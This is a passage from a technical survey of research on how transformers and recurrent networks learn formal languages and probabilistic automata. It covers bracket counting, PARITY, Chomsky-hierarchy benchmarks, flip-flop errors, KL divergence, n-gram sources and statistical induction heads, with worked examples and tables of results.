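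One transformer layer can count bracket depth. If each opening bracket contributes +1, each closing bracket contributes −1, and attention weights all positions equally, the average is the nesting depth divided by the length. After "(()", for example, it is 1/3. In a network trained on Shuffle-2, the output of attention correlated with this ratio at about 0.99.

The same transformers did badly on periodic languages. The simplest of these contains only strings made up entirely of an even number of a's. A transformer scored 100 per cent on it at the training lengths and zero on longer strings. On PARITY it scored 68.7 per cent at the training lengths and again zero on longer strings, while small LSTMs scored perfectly on both languages.

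Transformers extended 1-Dyck well, but when nesting depth was capped at two, accuracy was 74.6 per cent at the training lengths and 3.1 per cent beyond them. The capped language is lower in the Chomsky hierarchy, since a finite automaton can recognise it, but it is harder for the prediction task. Without a cap, an opening bracket is always a legal next symbol, so the network only needs to detect whether the depth is above zero. With a cap, it must also detect when the depth has reached the maximum. A network without position encoding cannot do this after a run of opening brackets, because the average is exactly 1 whether the run has one bracket or ten. Adding position encoding lets the network distinguish these runs but brings back the problem of unfamiliar positions. A special starting symbol would also help in principle, because its share of the average shrinks as the string grows.

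### Tasks from different levels of the hierarchy

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 20,910 models and 15 tasks. Each network read an input string and then wrote an answer, such as the string reversed. The transformers were encoders with five layers, vectors of 64 numbers and one of five ways of handling position. The networks trained for a million steps on fresh strings of 1 to 40 symbols and were tested on strings of 41 to 500. The score was the share of correct output symbols from the best of ten random seeds, and at least 90 per cent counted as success.

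The recurrent networks' results matched the Chomsky hierarchy fairly closely. A plain recurrent network solved all four regular tasks but none at higher levels. With a stack added, it also solved three of the four context-free tasks, and with a memory tape it solved four of the seven context-sensitive tasks.

Transformers solved only two tasks. Even Pairs, a regular task near the bottom of the hierarchy, amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols match. Sorting a string over five symbols, a context-sensitive task near the top, requires only a count of each symbol. Both tasks suit attention, which is good at looking up a position and at averaging. On PARITY, another regular task, the best transformer scored 52.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

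Unfamiliar positions probably explain part of this. Delétang and colleagues plotted the first-layer activations of transformers trained to reverse strings. The activations for strings of 50 symbols looked much like those for 40, but those for 150 looked completely different. This happened even though some of the positional encodings they tried had helped language models cope with longer text.

### Recognition and near misses

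Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* that the Chomsky hierarchy is about recognising languages, which is a different task from writing an answer. They trained networks to accept or reject strings for 18 languages. Each network had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. They trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, half of them valid, and tested on strings of up to 500 symbols.

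A recogniser needs invalid strings to train on, and how the researcher makes them can determine what the network learns. In the language 01, 0101, 010101 and so on, the symbols always alternate. A random string of 40 bits contains about twenty places where a symbol repeats, so even a crude detector will reject it. To make the network check the rule throughout the string, the researcher needs near misses, such as a valid string with one extra symbol inserted, which may contain only one repeat.

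Butoi and colleagues generated about half of their invalid strings at random and made the rest by applying a few random edits to valid ones. On the alternating language and on a bracket language with a maximum depth of three, the transformer they examined had the most trouble with strings one or two edits from validity, even though its training data included many of them. Transformers averaged 72 per cent on the alternating language across ten runs, and the best of a separate 40 reached 86 per cent.

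Bhattamishra and colleagues had reported 100 per cent on the same language, written with a's and b's. Their test strings were longer than the training strings, but the task was easier because the networks only had to predict what could come next. In a valid string, each a is followed by b, and each b is followed by another a or the end of the string, so a network can make every prediction from the current symbol alone. Butoi and colleagues' networks had to find a single fault anywhere in a string of up to 500 symbols.

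Mixed test sets also make middling scores hard to interpret. On their test set, a network that accepted every valid string, rejected every random one and wrongly accepted every near miss would score about 75 per cent. Their LSTMs reached 92 per cent on binary addition, but every error was on a string with the right format and the wrong sum, so the score doesn't show that the networks had nearly learned to add.

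The next table compares transformers on eight tasks that exist in both versions. The first column of scores comes from Delétang and colleagues, with the score for guessing in brackets. The other two columns come from Butoi and colleagues, and guessing always scores 50 in them.

| Task | Level | Writing the answer, best run | Accepting or rejecting, mean | Accepting or rejecting, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
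| Even Pairs | regular | 96.4 (50) | 99 | 100 |
| PARITY | regular | 52.0 (50) | 56 | 60 |
| Position on a five-point cycle | regular | 61.9 (20) | 84 | 93 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | regular | 24.2 (20) | 69 | 88 |
| Stack operations | context-free | 57.5 (50) | 66 | 87 |
| Missing symbol in a repeated string | context-sensitive | 56.4 (50) | 66 | 86 |
| Binary addition | context-sensitive | 54.3 (50) | 64 | 88 |
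| Sorting five symbols | context-sensitive | 91.9 (20) | 63 | 88 |

Sorting no longer counts as a success, and one likely reason is how it is scored. A network that miscounts by one when it sorts 500 symbols may get only one position wrong and still score 99.8 per cent, whereas a recogniser has to reject a string with that mistake.

In the recognition experiments, transformers did best on Even Pairs, on checking whether the first bit is 1, and on majority. All three are far less sensitive than PARITY. Recurrent networks did better on most of the other languages. Majority was the only language above the regular level on which any architecture reached 100 per cent.

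### Copying and crossing dependencies

Many linguists place human languages slightly above the context-free level, in a class called mildly context-sensitive. The classic evidence comes from Swiss German, where a series of nouns can precede a series of verbs with the links between them crossing. A simplified version is the language of strings made of n a's, m b's, n c's and m d's, in that order, so that there are as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's.

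*Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) tested transformers on this language and several relatives, including equal runs of up to five different symbols and scrambled versions in which only the symbol counts must match. Overall, the transformers handled new strings of familiar length well but did worse than LSTMs on longer ones.

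Transformers' accuracy on longer strings dropped most sharply for copying, where a valid string is some string w written twice. Both models were trained on w of up to 11 symbols. On held-out strings in that range, transformers scored 99.5 per cent and LSTMs 97.2. When w was one symbol longer, transformers fell to 51.3 per cent, barely better than guessing, while LSTMs scored 95.7. Palindromes and triple copies showed the same pattern.

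The invalid strings here were random, however, so the LSTMs may have scored highly by learning only a partial comparison. When w has 12 symbols, a network that compared only five of the twelve pairs of positions would reject about 97 per cent of random strings of the same length. In the harder recognition test with near misses and much longer strings, LSTMs averaged 69 per cent on a version of copying with a marker between the halves.

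### The flip-flop task

In all these experiments, networks could fail on longer strings because they had not seen those positions in training. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) ruled out that explanation by keeping every string at 512 symbols. Its task, a language version of the resettable memory cell from automata theory, requires the network to remember one bit.

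A flip-flop string alternates instructions and bits. The instruction w writes the next bit to memory, i means that the next bit should be ignored, and r reads the memory, so the bit after it must equal the one most recently written. In

w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0

the final bit has to be 0, because the only write stored a 0. The string w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0 is invalid, since the second write replaced the 0 with a 1. The network's task is to predict the bit after each r. A two-layer transformer can express the rule, using a head that looks up the latest write.

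In the training strings, 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore", and the rest were split equally between reads and writes. The main network had six layers and 19 million parameters. After training, networks of this kind typically made no errors on more than 26,000 reads in new strings from the same source. Liu and colleagues then tested them on sparse strings, with 98 per cent "ignore", and dense strings, with 10 per cent, using about 350,000 reads of each kind. The networks made rare, irregular errors on both, and the error rate varied greatly between random seeds and even between points in the same training run.

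The rule had not changed, and all of these strings could have occurred in training, though they were very unlikely to. In the training mix, fewer than 1% of reads come 50 or more instructions after the last write, compared with about half in the sparse strings. Attention spread over so many positions can become too weak to pick out the right one. In the dense strings, the last write is usually close by, but it may compete with a hundred earlier ones.

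Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers to look for ways to reduce these errors. Larger networks and more data of the same kind helped somewhat. Penalties that pushed attention onto a few positions cut errors by about a factor of ten, but some heads then focused on the wrong write instruction. Changing the data worked far better than anything else they tried. When they trained the main network on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings, errors almost vanished, and they found none in 6 of 25 runs. An LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained on the original mix for a twentieth as many steps, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

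A perfect score on held-out strings can therefore hide a defect when the test strings come from the same source as the training strings.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Test strings can also be new because they combine familiar parts in new ways. The best-known early test of this kind is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. The network translates commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. SCAN at first cast doubt on whether neural networks could recombine what they had learned. Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) recount in *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages* that another team soon showed that an off-the-shelf network could master the task.

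A single hand-made dataset evidently could not settle the question, so Valvoda and colleagues generated 2,800 tasks at random. Each was a finite-state transducer, a finite automaton that also writes output as it changes state. Most had between 10 and 100 states. For a typical transducer, they collected 20,000 input-output pairs, trained a network on 80 per cent and tested it on the rest. A new input takes the transducer through familiar transitions in a new order. The networks were LSTMs with attention, so the results may not apply to transformers.

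The networks tended either to learn a transducer completely or to fail outright, depending on how often each transition appeared in training. The threshold was about 400 examples per transition, or one string in forty in a training set of 16,000. Larger networks needed fewer examples. The all-or-nothing result makes sense because a network that gets one transition wrong may lose track of the state and make errors from then on.

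SCAN itself was an exception. As a transducer, it has 7,728 states, far too many for 20,000 examples to cover, yet the network learned it almost perfectly. Valvoda and colleagues point out that a small context-free grammar generates all of SCAN. A few grammar rules account for all the transducer's transitions, and training covers each rule many times. Measured by its number of grammar rules, SCAN is simple, even though its grammar is higher in the Chomsky hierarchy than the random transducers.

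This was also a mild test, because they divided SCAN at random without holding back any particular combination. Performance depends on which combinations are missing from training. Later research that they cite found that new combinations are harder when they contain a local structure unlike any in the training data. Networks also did worse on gSCAN, a successor in which the commands refer to objects on a grid.

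### Failed runs

Several of the failures above disappeared when the researchers changed something other than the language. Bhattamishra and colleagues tried a position encoding that alternates between −1 and 1. It raised a transformer's score on even-length strings of a's from 1.3 to 100 per cent, including on longer strings. The encoding supplied most of the answer by marking each position as odd or even, and it did not help when the length had to be a multiple of four. But the earlier failure clearly came from the encoding and not from the attention mechanism.

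The number of layers can matter just as much. In a variant of 1-Dyck, a special reset symbol cancels everything before it. One-layer transformers got at most 55.8 per cent of these strings right, even at the training lengths. Two-layer transformers got all of them right at those lengths and more than 99 per cent right at longer ones. For this language, Bhattamishra and colleagues also proved that a single layer of attention cannot carry out the reset directly.

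The effect of the training objective is less predictable. Ordinary next-token training has a drawback when networks are tested on longer strings, which Delétang and colleagues illustrate with palindromes. After a first "a", the next symbol of a two-letter palindrome must be "a", but in a three-letter one it is "a" only half the time. The correct probabilities depend on the string's length, which the network is not given, so a network that has learned the palindrome rule can still fail on longer strings. Training it to predict the set of legal next symbols avoids this problem. Butoi and colleagues compared training on recognition alone with versions that added next-token prediction, legal-symbol prediction or both. Recognition alone was most often the best, but no version was consistently best. Legal-symbol prediction was crucial for a simple recurrent network on Even Pairs, while next-token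 prediction made LSTMs worse at PARITY.

Results also vary by chance from one training run to another. Even with their best training objective, Butoi and colleagues' LSTMs averaged 90 per cent on PARITY with a standard deviation of 20 points, although an LSTM can solve the task perfectly. A researcher who trained only one LSTM could easily have concluded otherwise. This is why Delétang and colleagues report the best seed when they test whether an architecture can learn a task.

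A failed training run shows only that the model failed under the settings tried. Delétang and colleagues say that where an architecture failed in their experiments, their training did not find suitable weights, but they cannot guarantee that none exist.

Failures are stronger evidence when they recur in different set-ups and a proof helps to explain them. PARITY is the best example. Transformers failed to extend it to longer strings whether they had to predict legal symbols, write the answer or classify the string, and its high sensitivity gives a reason to expect this. But the networks in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* learned PARITY on strings of 100 bits when training supplied the running answer at every position. The repeated failures are therefore good evidence that transformers rarely learn to extend PARITY when training gives them only the final answer, but they don't rule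 out that some other form of training could teach it.

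## Training experiments on learning probabilities

A language model assigns each string a probability rather than accepting or rejecting it, so two models can allow the same strings but give them different probabilities. In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) object to most of the tests above because checking whether a network predicts the legal next symbols, or how many output symbols it gets right, treats a language model as a classifier. They instead trained networks on strings from probabilistic automata and measured how far each network's probabilities were from the automaton's.

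### Measuring the error in a distribution

Suppose that at some point in a string the next symbol is a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, and a network gives them 0.99 and 0.01. To calculate the KL divergence, take the logarithm of the true probability divided by the network's, for each symbol, and average the results using the true probabilities as weights:

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.01) = −0.246 + 0.864 = 0.618 bits.

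A second network gives the symbols probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so its divergence is 0.332 − 0.200 = 0.132 bits. Both networks give a the higher probability, so choosing the more probable symbol would be right 80 per cent of the time with either one. Both also give b a probability above zero. Only the divergence distinguishes them. It is much higher for the first network, which gives b a probability close to zero although b occurs one time in five.

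Because probabilities multiply along a string, their logarithms add. A network that is off by 0.1 bits at every position has a divergence of about 1 bit if strings average 10 symbols and 4 bits if they average 40.

The divergence also equals the network's average loss minus the entropy of the source, which is the loss a perfect predictor would have. Researchers estimate the loss from test strings and use an automaton to calculate the entropy exactly.

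### Random automata

Borenstein and colleagues generated 2,100 random automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. They drew 20,000 strings from each and trained about 15,000 transformers and 15,000 recurrent networks of various widths. They used a regression to estimate how the divergence changes with each property of the automaton when the others stay fixed.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about which string the automaton will produce. For comparison, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

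Each state of an automaton has a list of scores, one per symbol, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. The automaton's rank is the smallest number of lists from which the lists of all its states can be built by scaling and adding. If state A has the scores (1, 0, −1), B has (0, 2, −2) and C has (1, 2, −3), then C's list is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2. Borenstein and colleagues proved that a network can match an automaton exactly only if the vectors from which it computes its predictions have at least as many numbers as the rank.

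The table shows the estimated change in divergence when each property increases by one standard deviation.

| Property | Transformers | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average string length | +11.70 | +3.21 |
| Rank | +2.99 | +4.10 |
| Number of symbols | +2.10 | not significant |
| Number of transitions | +0.64 | not significant |
| Number of states | +0.60 | +0.68 |
| Width of the network | −2.76 | −0.63 |
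| Entropy | −7.89 | −0.88 |

Rank mattered more than the number of states for both architectures, which fits the theorem. An automaton with many states is easier to learn if the states' probabilities follow a few shared patterns.

Automata with more random output were easier to learn. In the extreme case, where every symbol is equally likely in every state, the network can ignore the states and always output the same probabilities. The randomness itself does not increase the divergence, because the calculation subtracts the entropy.

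The effect of length is harder to interpret. It arises partly because errors add up along a string. That probably does not explain all of it, because the transformers' typical divergence was about one and a half times that of the recurrent networks (13.5 against 8.7), while their length coefficient was more than three times as large. But length and entropy are also closely linked, since longer strings usually contain more total randomness. When linked properties get large coefficients with opposite signs, neither coefficient reliably measures that property's own effect.

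Borenstein and colleagues could not afford to tune the transformers separately for each language, although they expect the trends to hold with better training.

### Sources with a short memory

An n-gram source is a Markov chain with a memory of n − 1 symbols. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that transformers with hard or sparse attention can represent any such source exactly. In one of their constructions, n − 1 attention heads each look up one of the preceding symbols.

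In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) then tested whether training finds such solutions. In some of their sources, each context had random next-symbol probabilities, unrelated to those of any other context. In others, one formula set the probabilities for all contexts, so similar contexts had similar continuations, as they often do in real language.

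The experiments compared transformers with methods that estimate probabilities by counting. If "ab" occurs ten times in the training data and c follows it seven times, a counting method estimates the probability of c after "ab" as 0.7. Smoothing adjusts the estimates so that continuations missing from the data do not get a probability of zero. The comparison also included a small neural network that receives only the last n − 1 symbols. The table gives the divergence for some of the sources.

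| Source | Counting | Fixed-window network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 6, 8 symbols, unrelated contexts | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
| n = 6, 16 symbols, unrelated contexts | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| n = 6, 16 symbols, shared formula | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| n = 12, 256 symbols, shared formula | 89.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

With 16 symbols and n = 6, there are 16⁵ possible contexts, about a million. The training set had 50,000 strings of about 40 symbols, so each context occurred about twice on average. Even counting did badly when the contexts were unrelated, because two examples are too few to estimate a distribution over 16 symbols well. With 8 symbols there are only 32,768 contexts, and counting did well, but the transformers still had a divergence of 67.

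The transformers and the fixed-window network both did badly there because they could not accurately store thousands of unrelated distributions. Finding the relevant symbols was probably not the transformers' difficulty, since the fixed-window network received those symbols directly and did about as badly. When the contexts shared a formula, the fixed-window network was the best method in all these comparisons. The transformers beat counting on the larger sources, with n of 8 or 12, but not on the small ones.

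In a regression over the sources with a shared formula, the divergence depended most on how much the symbols shared parameters. It was lower when each symbol had a short vector that fed into common parameters than when each had its own parameters. Longer contexts and larger alphabets made learning harder. More layers and heads helped, and sparse attention, which can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero, helped slightly. The factors in the regression accounted for about two thirds of the variation in divergence.

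### Local predictability

*Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) defines m-local entropy as the average uncertainty about the next symbol given only the previous m − 1 symbols, whereas entropy measures the uncertainty given the whole preceding string. The measure derives from a theory of human reading in which people have trouble with words that depend on distant context because their memory is limited.

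In one language, each string consists of two random bits, each written twice in a row, such as 0011. A second language swaps the middle two symbols of every string, so 0011 becomes 0101. Every string still contains two random bits, so the entropy of both languages is 2 bits. In the first language, the next bit equals the previous one five times out of six on average, and the 2-local entropy (ignoring the end of the string) is 0.65 bits. In the second, the previous bit gives no information about the next, so the 2-local entropy is 1 bit and a predictor needs to look two symbols back.

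Someya and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They rearranged the sentences of an English corpus in several ways, such as reversing them, moving all the even-numbered words to the front, or shuffling words within short windows. Each rearrangement was reversible and kept the sentence length, so the total entropy and the average uncertainty per word given the full context stayed the same. Transformers and LSTMs both did worse on the versions with higher local entropy. The same relationship held in a second experiment with random probabilistic automata, so it was not specific to English or to these rearrangements.

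This is compatible with the finding that high-entropy automata are easier to learn. Total entropy measures randomness that no predictor can remove. Local entropy also includes uncertainty that a predictor could remove by looking further back, which the networks had difficulty doing. But a rearrangement changes local entropy along with how far apart related words are and how regular those distances are, and a correlation across languages cannot show which of these changes caused the difficulty.

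### Setting the number of occurrences

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* that such correlations can be badly misleading, and cite the experiments of Borenstein and Someya as examples of the usual method. They study how a network's performance on a pattern depends on how often the pattern occurs in training.

Their example is an automaton with two branches. If the first symbol is a, the rest of the string is a's too. If the first symbol is b, the string can contain any number of a's but must have an odd number of b's, which makes this branch a version of PARITY. A researcher could study how the number of PARITY strings affects learning by raising the probability of starting with b, but this would also change the length of the strings.

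For example, suppose the automaton stops with probability 0.1 whenever it is allowed to. In the first branch it can stop after any a, so strings average 10 symbols. In the second it can stop only when the number of b's is odd, so strings average 19 symbols if a and b are equally likely when it continues. The overall average is 10.9 symbols when 10 per cent of strings start with b, and 18.1 when 90 per cent do. If a network does badly on PARITY in the corpus with fewer b strings, the reason could be the shortage of examples, the different mix of lengths or the difficulty of PARITY itself.

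In the usual method, which Snæbjarnarson and colleagues call correlational, the researcher draws many sets of probabilities for the automaton, samples a corpus from each, trains networks on the corpora, and plots their error against the number of times the pattern happened to occur. Corpora with few occurrences therefore tend to come from different automata than corpora with many.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead fix the number of occurrences and sample a corpus with exactly that number, whatever the automaton's probabilities are. Sampling corpora until one happens to have the right number would take far too long, because the chance of success falls exponentially as the target moves away from the expected number. Their program first computes the probabilities of different counts. Suppose a string visits a given state 0, 1 or 2 times with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the researcher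 wants two strings with exactly two visits in total. The visits can split as 0 + 2, 1 + 1 or 2 + 0, with probabilities 0.10, 0.09 and 0.10. The program picks a split in proportion to these probabilities, then generates each string with its assigned number of visits.

The program obtains these probabilities by replacing every transition probability in the automaton with a list of probabilities, one for each possible count, and combining the lists so that counts add up along a path. The researchers call this arithmetic the binning semiring. In practice, this method was about a hundred times faster than discarding corpora.

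They also had to measure the error separately for each state, because an average over the whole automaton can hide a failure. In the branch with b's, the true probability of stopping is 0.1 after an odd number of b's and zero after an even number, but a network that ignores parity might predict 0.05 at every position. If it divides the remaining probability among the other symbols in the correct proportions, its error after an odd number of b's is only 0.03 bits per symbol.

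For the two-branch automaton, they drew 200 sets of probabilities and trained small transformers and LSTMs, with about 128,000 parameters each, on corpora of 500 strings. They trained ten networks of each type on each corpus and kept the best. At every position, they trained the networks on the automaton's full next-symbol distribution rather than only on the symbol that came next. This way, a network does not learn the wrong probabilities from a corpus with an unusual number of visits.

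As the number of visits to the odd state grew, the transformer's error there levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. A shortage of examples therefore doesn't explain the transformer's failure, at least in this range. The result fits the proofs that high sensitivity makes PARITY hard for transformers.

The two methods gave different curves even for this small automaton. The difference was most striking in an experiment with 952 random automata, each with 50 states and 10 symbols. When the researchers set the number of times a chosen symbol occurred, the error on that symbol fell as the number rose. In the correlational data, the error rose until about 250 occurrences and then fell. The initial rise appears because few automata naturally produce a symbol so rarely, and those that do are easier to learn for other reasons. It does not show that more examples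 make a symbol harder to learn.

To check whether this resulted only from comparing differently built automata, they fixed the transitions of one 40-state automaton and varied only its probabilities. The two methods still differed for most of the states they examined. With few occurrences, the gap was close to a factor of ten or more for some of those states.

The control is incomplete because, although it breaks the link between the number of occurrences and the choice of automaton, 500 strings with more visits to the odd state must still contain either more PARITY strings or longer ones. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also tested only one size of each architecture and do not present their results as a thorough comparison of the two. They did not repeat the earlier analyses of rank and local entropy, so those findings may well be right. But those findings are still associations, and the reversed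 curve shows that an association of this kind can have the wrong sign.

### Languages learned from the prompt

In the experiments so far, the network learned one language by adjusting its weights. A large language model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) studies this ability with a controlled task. The prompt contains strings from an unfamiliar formal language, and the network has to produce more strings from the same language.

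Transformers were better at this than the other architectures in the comparison. They succeeded with attention heads that work like induction heads but match the last few symbols instead of only the current one. These heads can help the model apply the counting method to the prompt instead of the training set. If "ab" has occurred three times in the prompt, followed twice by c and once by d, the head can help the model predict c with probability 2/3 and d with probability 1/3.

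Akyürek and colleagues then built heads of this kind into other architectures, which improved performance on the formal languages and, in models with 340 million parameters, on natural text. In one architecture, heads that matched contexts of several lengths reduced perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, four times as much as heads that matched only one symbol. The improvement suggests that models of that size do not learn the mechanism well enough from text alone.

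*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares how well pretrained models learn a language from examples in the prompt and from fine-tuning, which means further training. The researchers tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on six languages based on two probabilistic grammars, whose rules expand symbols step by step. One rule, for example, turns a symbol into either "9 8 7" or "8 7", each with probability 0.5. Both methods received the same examples, between 1 and 1,024 strings, and the researchers used the best settings they found for each.

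Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting by testing whether a model gives valid strings a lower loss than invalid ones, some of which were valid strings with a few random edits. KL divergence would not have made a fair comparison, because a fine-tuned model sees only the test string, while a prompted model sees it after a long list of examples, so a difference in their probabilities could come from the prompt itself. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. However, this test again measures recognition, so a model could get a perfect score even if its probabilities for the valid strings were quite wrong.

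Fine-tuning worked better than learning from the prompt when the test strings came from the training language, although a few models did almost as well from the prompt. When the test strings came from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the languages were similar. The models all performed about equally well after fine-tuning, but their results varied a lot when they learned from the prompt, with larger models doing better.

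The results also depended on which tokens stood for the symbols, even when the grammar stayed the same. A learner that used only the pattern in the prompt would not be affected, so associations from pretraining probably interfered. Networks trained from scratch on a sandbox task have no such associations, so the findings of Akyürek and colleagues may not apply to pretrained models.

### Grammars estimated from real text

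Random automata and small grammars are far simpler than any human language. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema tried to get closer to English while still generating the data from a known grammar. They estimated a probabilistic grammar from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. The grammar had about 2.5 million rules and a vocabulary of more than 54,000 words. They used it to generate 7.5 million new sentences and trained small language models on them.

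They measured performance by perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits per word. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely words. With this grammar, the lowest possible perplexity for predicting each word from the preceding ones is 183.1. A model with the GPT-2 architecture and 12.7 million parameters reached 192.8, 5 per cent above the minimum, which is a difference in loss of about 0.07 bits per word. Calculating the minimum was so slow that they based it on a sample of 1,100 words, so the gap is an estimate.

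A model with the same architecture, trained on the original English sentences, had a perplexity of only 115.0. Real sentences are more predictable because their words fit together in meaning, so the lower perplexity doesn't make this model the better learner. Sentences generated by the grammar lose much of this fit, as in "Josh kept departing thirty hundred alibis no king." No one knows the lowest possible perplexity for the English sentences, so it is unclear how much of the 115.0 is the model's error and how much is uncertainty that no model could remove.

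A known minimum also allows comparisons between different prediction tasks. Masked models predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, which is easier than predicting the next word. The best of them reached a perplexity of 71.1, far lower than 192.8 but still 11 per cent above the masked task's minimum of 63.9. Masked models improved little after about 500,000 training sentences, while next-word models kept getting closer to their minimum.

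Jumelet and Zuidema also see text generated from a known grammar as a way to test methods for looking inside models. If a method finds no trace of a grammatical rule in a model trained on English, the method may have missed the rule, the model may not have learned it, or fluent English may not depend on it in the way linguists describe. With a known grammar, researchers can rule out the last possibility by checking that the rule was used to generate the text.

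## How patterns appear during training

Most of the experiments above measure a network after training. Researchers can also save copies of the network during training and check which patterns each copy has learned. Networks often learn a crude version of a rule first and keep it for a long time, and some never learn the full rule.

### A network that stops at symbol frequencies

Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, trained transformers on a Markov chain with two symbols. In one of their chains, 1 follows 0 with probability 0.5 and 0 follows 1 with probability 0.8. In the long run, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) of the symbols are ones, or 38.5 per cent. A network that has learned only this frequency gives 1 a probability of 0.385 at every position, and its average loss is

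−0.385 ln 0.385 − 0.615 ln 0.615 = 0.666 nats.

A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms, and it equals about 1.44 bits.

A network that has learned the true transitions does better. After a 0, both symbols are equally likely, and the average loss is 0.693. After a 1, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the average loss is 0.500. Weighting these by how often 0 and 1 occur gives

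0.615 × 0.693 + 0.385 × 0.500 = 0.619 nats,

which is the lowest loss any predictor can reach. A one-layer transformer can express this solution without using attention at all, because it only needs the current symbol. But when Makkuva and colleagues trained one with tied weights, its loss often settled at 0.666.

Tied weights mean that the network uses the same vectors to represent the symbols it reads and to score the symbols it might predict, which is common practice in large language models. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, reduced the network to a few parameters, which makes it easier to see why tying causes trouble. In the simplest version, reading a 1 instead of a 0 changes the log-odds that the next symbol is 1 by

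e² · (1 + 2w|w|),

where e is the size of the tied vector and w represents the feed-forward weights. For this chain the correct value is −1.39, because a 1 is less likely after a 1 than after a 0. Training normally starts with e and w near zero, where the formula can only give a small positive number, since e² is never negative. Moving e away from zero in either direction therefore makes the predictions worse, and training pushes it back. When e is zero, the network cannot distinguish the two symbols, so the best it can do is predict their overall frequencies. The formula turns negative only if w falls below about −0.71, but changing w has almost no effect on the output while e is close to zero.

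The network is stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change reduces the loss, though a better setting exists elsewhere. With the usual starting weights, this happens in chains whose two switching probabilities add to more than 1, so each symbol is less likely after itself than after the other. With switching probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the formula has the right sign from the start, and the network learned the transitions.

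Untying the network's input and output vectors or changing its starting weights can fix the problem without altering the data. If the vectors are untied, meaning separate, their product can be negative, and the local minimum becomes a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Untied networks reached the optimum. In *Local to Global*, the tied network learned the transitions when its embedding started at 0.5 in every coordinate and its two feed-forward matrices started at 1 and −1. The paper proves that, in the two-parameter version, the starting point determines whether training ends at the symbol frequencies or at the true transitions. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, but the experiment with the full one-layer network agrees with it.

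In networks with two or more layers, the loss also reached the optimum. It first plateaued at the level achieved by predicting from symbol frequencies alone, then dropped. Makkuva and colleagues leave open why this happens.

When each symbol in a chain depended on the symbol two positions earlier, transformers of every depth tested predicted only the symbol frequencies, even with the easier probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. They learned the chain once their attention was limited to recent symbols. A one-layer network succeeded with windows of up to about 50 symbols but failed with 100, and deeper networks needed shorter windows. Svete and Cotterell proved that transformers can represent chains like this one, so the failure came from training.

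### How an induction head works

In those experiments the transition probabilities never changed, so the network could store them in its weights. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) used a new, randomly drawn chain for every training sequence, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. This makes the task a form of in-context learning.

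Suppose the sequence so far is a b a c a b a. Four of the seven symbols are a's, so a network that uses only symbol frequencies will predict another a. But of the three earlier a's, two were followed by b and one by c, so b is the better guess.

A transformer with two attention layers can work this out as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | a | c | a | b | a |
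| Previous symbol, copied by layer 1 | – | a | b | a | c | a | b |
| Attention from position 7 in layer 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies its symbol. In the second layer, position 7, which holds an a, attends to every position whose copied symbol is a. These are positions 2, 4 and 6, which hold b, c and b. Averaging them gives a probability of 2/3 for b and 1/3 for c.

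The second layer's head is what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. It averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current symbol, instead of copying what followed just one. Researchers have also found induction heads in large language models.

A single head in one layer could find the earlier a's, but those positions have no record of what came next, and the positions that hold b and c have no record of what came before. The first layer supplies this information, and the second can then use it for the lookup. Liu and colleagues note that several studies have shown two layers are enough.

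The best possible prediction differs slightly from the average in the table. In the main experiments, all transition probabilities were equally likely in advance, so the optimal estimate adds one to each count. With three symbols, this gives 3/6 for b, 2/6 for c and 1/6 for a. The correction matters less as sequences get longer. The trained transformers came close to optimal performance.

### From symbol frequencies to pairs

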